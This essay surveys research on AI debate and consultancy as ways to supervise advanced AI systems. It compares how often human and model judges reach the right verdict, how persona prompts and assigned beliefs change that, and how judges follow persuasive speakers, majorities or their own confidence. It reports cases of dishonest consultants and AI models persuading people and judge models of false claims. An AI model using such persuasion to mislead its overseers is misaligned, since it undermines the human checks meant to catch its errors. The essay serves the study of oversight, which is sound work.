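Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to replace them with language models that imitate people with particular beliefs. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that matched their human participants in age, gender, education, politics, where they lived and what they believed about COVID-19. In one version the debaters could see the judge's persona, and in another they couldn't. These were the results after debate:

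| Judge | Right verdicts |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters couldn't see | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona the debaters could see | 78.5% |

The researchers see promise in persona judges for supervising advanced systems. But GPT-4o was right 78% of the time when pretending to be people who were right 70% of the time, which is odd, especially since about half of those people were chosen for their scepticism. If the personas had given GPT-4o the beliefs of real participants, its accuracy should have been closer to theirs.

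GPT-4o's agreement with human judges also suggests that it imitated them poorly. After a debate, it agreed with the human judge on 67.9% of claims without a persona and 66.1% with one. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. Personas increased agreement in consultancy, from 52.2% to 64.7%. But in debate, where the accuracy gain appeared, giving the model a person's politics and beliefs did not improve its predictions of that person's verdict.

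Carro and colleagues put beliefs into models more forcefully, by stating a true or false general belief in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Before debate, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 91% of the specific questions correctly when given the true belief and 13% when given the false one. Debate moved its answers further toward the belief it was given, changing its accuracy to 93% and 8%. With a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 17% to 6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%.

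These assigned views are hardly prior beliefs of the kind that matters in a human judge. Claude Sonnet 4 got 85% right without the instructions, so it evidently had the relevant knowledge and was role-playing. Its instructions were to answer from the assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. As the researchers acknowledge, a model that stays wrong may just be following the first instruction more closely than the second.

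Models without assigned beliefs give a better idea of how debate affects a model's own answers, and the results vary by model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop may be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. The models had probably seen most of these facts in training, so the debate gave them little new information but could still mislead them.

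### Following the truth or the better speaker

If the more impressive speaker has the correct answer in 80% of debates, a judge who always believes that speaker will score 80% without weighing any evidence. AI debate relies on the assumption that arguing for the truth makes a debater more convincing, so following the more impressive speaker might be good enough in practice. It fails when the debater with the wrong answer is much more skilled than the other.

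Consultancy makes the difference easy to measure, because the researchers decide when the speaker is wrong. Let $a_R$ be the share of cases in which judges accept a consultant's answer when it is right, and $a_W$ the share in which they accept it when it is wrong. If consultants are wrong half the time, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[a_R + (1 - a_W)\bigr]$$

A judge can score 50% by believing every consultant or by ignoring them all and tossing a coin. If $a_R$ and $a_W$ are the shares of right and wrong answers a judge accepts, the gap $a_R - a_W$ measures how well the judge tells right from wrong, and the average of the two measures how readily the judge goes along with the speaker. Dishonest human consultants deceived Michael and colleagues' judges 40% of the time. Since overall accuracy was 74%, the judges must have accepted about 88% of the right answers, so they were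 fairly trusting but could often tell right answers from wrong ones.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that many of the errors in those sessions came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. This problem is unrelated to the judge's stubbornness, and an opponent can fix it by quoting the passage the consultant left out.

In most debates one of the two answers is correct, so they don't show how a judge can fail when both are wrong. Elasky and Nakasako describe tests on coding problems in which two participants, both GPT-5, each proposed a solution, and both could be wrong. A judge model that saw the solutions without any arguments endorsed a wrong one 30% of the time. This rose to 39% after two separate consultancies and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, the judge reached the correct verdict after only 11% of debates. It seems to have assumed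 that one side had to win.

The researchers got better results with a later design, in which a critic responds to a single solution and is free to agree with it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about those experiments, reports that when debate helped, it was mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong answers. It mattered whether a judge checked the solution in response to the criticism or just took the critic's word for it. If the critic was usually right, accuracy alone wouldn't distinguish those two judges.

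Judges who discuss a debate can also go wrong by following the majority. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate. Copies in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. A lone copy assigned a true belief gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while a lone copy assigned a false belief gave up the wrong answer 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. People did best when they didn't discuss the debate. When the researchers sorted human judges into groups of three and took a majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it.

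In two studies, judges' confidence after a debate also helped indicate whether their answers were right. Carro and colleagues found that 61% of all answers from human judges who had read a debate were right, compared with 75% of the answers given with a confidence of at least 85. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 88% of the time when they put the probability of their answer at 95% or more, so their confidence was clearly too high.

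Confidence before any discussion may be a much weaker sign that someone is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which a single model tried to persuade people of true and false claims. People were at least 90% confident in about a fifth of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. The model persuaded unsure people of falsehoods as successfully as of truths. It was less successful with falsehoods than with truths only among people who were already confident of the truth.

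Nobody argued back in those conversations. Khan and colleagues found that when debaters faced an opponent, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because skill helped a debater more when it had the correct answer. It is uncertain whether that will continue. In one of the persuasion experiments, arguing for the truth gave models a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* suggests that this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive.
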